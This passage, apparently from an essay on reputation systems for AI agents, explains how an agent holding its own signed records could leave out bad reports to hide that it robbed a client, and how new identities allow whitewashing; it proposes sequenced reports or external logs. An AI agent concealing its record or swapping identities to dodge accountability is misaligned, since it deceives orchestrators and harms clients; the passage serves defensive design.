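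If Quillbrook carries its own records, it can leave out the bad ones. Every signature will be valid, and the orchestrator will see 409 good invoices from one client and nothing from the client it robbed. To prevent this, issuers could number their reports on each agent in sequence or publish them in a log that the agent doesn't control, so that a missing report leaves a visible gap. Chishti and colleagues note that the operator of an ordinary signed log can also delete entries selectively, which is their main reason for using a blockchain. Even a complete log covers only one identity, so it doesn't prevent whitewashing.
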